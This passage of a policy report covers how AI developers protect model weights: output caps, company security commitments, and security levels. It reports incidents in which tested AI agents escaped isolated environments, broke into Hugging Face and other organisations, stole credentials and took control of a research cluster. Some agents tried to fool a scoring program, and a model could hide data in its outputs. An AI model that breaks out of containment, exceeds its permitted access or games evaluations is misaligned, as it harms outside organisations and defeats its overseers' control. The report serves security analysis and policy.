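Services that produce speech, images or video need to send out far more data than text services do. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* gives one estimate for such use of about 243 million bits per user per day, a thousand times the figure for text. A cap of 250 kilobits per second would then serve about 90 people. Recomputing answers might help too, but the published tests cover only text.

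Neither measure protects small secrets well. An encryption key may be only 256 bits long, so it would take a fraction of a second to send under even the strictest practical cap. If the company keeps encrypted backups of its weights in a less secure place, a thief with the key may be able to take the weights from there and avoid the slow connection. The company therefore has to guard its keys and backups separately.

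Recomputation also fails if the model itself has learned to put secret data in its answers. The trusted copy would give the same answers, so the check would not detect the leak. A cap would still limit how much secret data such a model could send out.

An intruder may also leave the weights where they are and run the model on the company's own chips. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, but it could still do great harm, and the results may be small enough to fit under the cap.

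Finally, a limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a drive or a server. Someone who takes a one-terabyte drive out of the building in ten minutes has moved the data at about 13 gigabits per second, more than 50,000 times the rate at which stealing it over the network would take a year. But with the limit in place, a state that could otherwise have stolen the model from its own territory would need somebody at the site, who would have to get past the guards and risk arrest.

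## What AI companies have in place, where it has failed and what more would cost

Limits on outbound data, two-person rules and staff vetting protect model weights only where companies use them. The leading American developers have published security commitments, but few say which attackers they expect to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Neither company reported losing any weights, but OpenAI took about a week to notice its model's break-in, and its repairs delayed its research.

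### What the companies promise

The table compares the published policies of five companies. The Anthropic row describes the standard that the company activated in May 2025, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out. The OpenAI row combines the company's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The other rows describe frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025.

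| Company | Ability that triggers more security | Attackers to stop | Attackers left out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making weapons of mass destruction | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, untargeted state campaigns | States that target the company; insiders with access to systems that handle weights | The company, with some outside review |
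| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement | Not named | Not named | Internal advisory group, board committee, outside auditors |
| Google DeepMind | Dangerous ability in weapons, cyberattack, manipulation or AI research | Those at SL2, rising to SL3 or SL4 for AI research | Those above the chosen level | Internal councils |
| Meta | Ability to enable a catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attack | Not named | Not named | Senior managers |
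| xAI | None stated | Motivated thieves who do not work for a state | States | Mainly its own staff |

Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect model weights from insiders shortly before the promise took effect. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from 14 May 2025, and the company activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Anthropic counts as sophisticated anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, so the exclusion covers the employees best placed to steal them.

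Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, can request an external review of those reports and must approve the reviewers.

OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access and restricts outgoing connections by default. Outside auditors check its controls against SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which are common business standards. These audits can show that a company follows sound procedures, but they do not measure whether it could withstand a spy service. OpenAI's public framework only summarizes what it prepares under the EU's Code of Practice, so the full version may name the attackers that the Code requires OpenAI to specify.

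Google DeepMind is the only one of the five to use RAND's scale, and it presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of an AI research team. For a model that gives dangerous help with cyberattacks, it recommends only SL2, which means protection against professional hackers looking for easy targets. Criminal groups that SL3 is meant to stop could well want such a model.

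Meta wrote its framework when it still published most of its leading models. For the most dangerous ones, it promised to prevent theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition lets Meta decide that protection costs too much.

### Anthropic's measures in practice

Anthropic has described its security measures in more detail than most companies. When it activated its standard in May 2025, it said it was using more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. It called the limits preliminary, and at first they mainly helped its security systems notice and block unusually large transfers. Anthropic expected to lower them over time, until even a thief who had broken into much of the network would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed.

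Anthropic had set out its plans for access in October 2024. Nobody would keep permanent, powerful access to the weights. An employee who needed access would give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would then expire. Researchers would get tools that let them work with a model without touching the weight file. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices, such as the recorder OpenAI found in its conference room.

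Two-party approval hinders even the insiders whom Anthropic's standard does not promise to protect against, because an engineer who can request access still needs a colleague to agree. But outsiders cannot tell from a list of measures how strictly staff apply them, or how low the data limits have become.

### What Chinese developers disclose

Leading Chinese developers disclose much less about how they protect weights. They publish many of their best models, which then need no protection. But every developer has unreleased models, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest closed.

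Z.AI signed the commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which include protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies signed a Chinese industry pledge that covers the security of AI infrastructure in general terms. None of these companies appears to have published a security standard that names the attackers their defences must stop. Foreign governments therefore have little basis for judging how easily a criminal group could steal an unreleased Chinese model, although the lack of a published standard does not show that the companies' security is poor.

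### Outside estimates of the levels reached

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3. Her estimate is among the better informed because security engineers from those companies take part in her task force. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, similarly places its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025. Both estimates are informed opinion, and neither is based on a published audit.

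Anthropic's 2025 standard roughly matches RAND's SL3 for outside attackers but falls short on insiders, whom SL3 is also supposed to stop. Companies have tightened their security since these estimates, especially after the incidents of July 2026, so some may now meet SL3 in full. There is no good public evidence that any of them protects all its frontier weights at SL4, the first level meant to stop most state operations.

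### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyberattack abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. For the tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure everything the models could do. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

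According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used an outside customer's account on another service to store what they took. A secret key that OpenAI's software used to issue credentials also leaked. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

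*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) does not list model weights among the losses, though it does not expressly say that none left. A cap on outbound data cannot protect a secret as small as the key that was lost.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. An internal team saw unauthorised internet use in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents then overloaded a shared server, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the server, made some security fixes and restarted the tests on 7 July.

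Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the attack on 20 July.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour and counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Most could already produce the test's answers by cheating, and they were trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were trying to evade.

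The research environment may not be where OpenAI keeps its best-protected weights. But staff who overlooked hundreds of noisy agents for weeks might also overlook a thief trying to stay hidden.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first had to secure the research model itself. On 28 July, in an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every model in the same family, but on 29 July it shut down another version it had only then identified. An accurate register of copies, as called for in the EU's Code, would have sped this up.

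OpenAI also isolated the machines that run code written by models, and cut or narrowed their outside connections. It extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company tuned the monitor knowing what had happened, and the next incident may look different.

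OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a serious problem in another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour is fast for a human investigation, but it would let an intruder copy 450 gigabytes over an uncapped connection of 1 gigabit per second, nearly half of a one-terabyte model. At 10 gigabits per second, copying the whole model would take under 14 minutes. Monitoring of this kind works much better when combined with a cap on outbound data.

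In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) separately warned that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 text, had pointed out that OpenAI did not yet specify those safeguards. The company has now supplied some, including stronger encryption and protection of weights, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet the new rules.

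### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Axios identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helps it run tests, had left the test environment connected.

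TechSpot reported that Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence of how often a model would break into real systems given the chance, because many of the runs may have had no open connection.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discusses a separate case that the UK's AISI reported on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The case shows that keeping models offline solves only part of the problem, since useful agents often need internet access.

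No one has reported that Claude's weights got out in any of these incidents. An agent's commands usually run on different machines from its weights, so a model can reach the internet without moving its weights there. To move them, it would also have to get into the systems that store or run them.

Anthropic responded with real-time monitoring, stronger isolation of test environments and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). These measures would help contain a model that tried to steal its own weights but would do less against a bribed employee.

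### Unauthorised use of a restricted model

The best-known report of outsiders gaining access to a restricted model concerns Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 for selected partners only. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group had been using the model since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information from a leak at Mercor, which supplies AI training services. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

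Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm that the access had occurred. It had seen no evidence of effects on its core systems, according to The Next Web. If the report is right, the group could use the model but did not have the weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access. The case still shows how partners can weaken a company's control, because each one adds staff and computers that the company does not manage.

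### Slower research

OpenAI's repairs give an unusually clear idea of how much research time security takes. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A company that spent $1 billion a year on running those models would pay about $200 million more to monitor them.

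Some of this happened because OpenAI acted late. It had to stop work already under way and move it to safer systems one piece at a time. A company that builds the protections in from the start avoids those interruptions, but it still has to pay for the monitoring and wait for approvals.

A company that worries about its lead should count theft as a delay too. Suppose it is six months ahead and tighter security slows its research by 10%, so that it loses about 1.2 months of its lead in a year. If a theft would wipe out all six months, the security is worth the delay when it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. That is a demanding test, so a company that considered only its lead might reasonably reject the strictest measures. The case for those measures depends heavily on the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else.

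### Foreign staff

Strict vetting could shut out many of the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on, including people who pose no risk. Excluding them can also harm security, because a researcher who leaves for a foreign rival takes valuable know-how along.

Companies can turn away fewer people by keeping the strictest checks for the few who control the weights. Most researchers need to run experiments on a model, and tools like those Anthropic planned let them do so without being able to copy it. This works less well at SL5, because a laboratory that moved all its research into the protected zone would have to turn away many more people.

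### Less outside scrutiny

Companies can also use security as an excuse for secrecy. Hugging Face, an outsider, first made the July break-in public. Companies that share less with researchers and journalists will find it easier to hide such failures or to exaggerate how safe their models are.

Reviewers do not need a copy of the weights to investigate an incident. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and let them talk to staff. The scope OpenAI set limited them more, because it covered only the events of 7 to 13 July and left out the warnings the company had missed in May and June.

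Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic says METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. These terms are better, but the company under investigation still negotiates them. A law could let a public body choose the reviewers and the period they examine, without removing the model weights from the building.

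Some safety research requires direct access to the weights. Visiting researchers could do it inside the secure facility, as outside scientists already do at some government laboratories. They would work more slowly, and the company would have to let them publish unwelcome results.

### Dependence on government

A company that wants to reach SL5 will probably need government help, and the officials who provide it gain influence that they could use against the company. Anthropic's experience this year shows the risk. The Pentagon punished it after a dispute over military use, and the Commerce Department forced two of its models offline.

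Refusing all help would not make a company independent of the government, since the Commerce Department did not need a security partnership to send its letter in June. A company can accept warnings about spies without giving officials the weights or the power to approve its research. Congress could reduce the danger further by assigning security assistance to an agency that neither buys AI nor licenses its export. It would be harder to stop intelligence agencies from using what they learned about a company's defences to break into its systems.

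### Power in a few hands

If security works, a few executives and officials may control models that nobody else can use or examine. They could use a secret model to gain an advantage over competitors or political opponents. Expensive rules would also favour the largest companies, which can spread the cost over more customers.

Stealing models would not spread the power of advanced AI fairly, since the people most able to steal them are spies and criminals. A company can also keep its weights secret while telling the public that a model exists, what it can do and who is using it. Joint approval also helps, provided the second person is free to refuse. Two employees who answer to the same chief executive are a weak check on that executive, so an outside trustee or inspector should see the records of how a company uses its most capable models.

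Lawmakers can limit the burden on smaller companies by tying the rules to a model's abilities, as AI companies' own policies do. A start-up whose model is no better than one anybody can download would then face no extra requirements. One that built a dangerous model could rent space in a shared secure facility.

### Who should pay

Companies profit from their models and would lose money from a theft, so they should pay for ordinary protection. But on their own they will spend too little, because a theft would also harm others. Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the measure saves the company only $50 million a year on average, so the company will not buy it. If the stolen model would also do $3 billion of harm to hospitals, banks and other victims, the measure saves $200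 million a year in total, twice what it costs. A legal requirement or a subsidy could correct this underspending.

Security costs could be divided between AI companies and the government using nuclear power as a model. American plant owners must protect their reactors against attackers up to a level that the regulator sets, but they don't have to defend against an enemy state. Similarly, AI companies could pay for protection up to about SL3, and for much of SL4. The government would pay for defenses against the most capable states that only it can provide, and for research on secure chips, which every developer could use.

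Congress could eventually cover the government's share of the cost by charging fees to developers of the most dangerous models. The US nuclear regulator already recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it oversees. Taxpayers would still have to pay at first, because the chips and buildings take years to prepare and few developers yet have models that need them.
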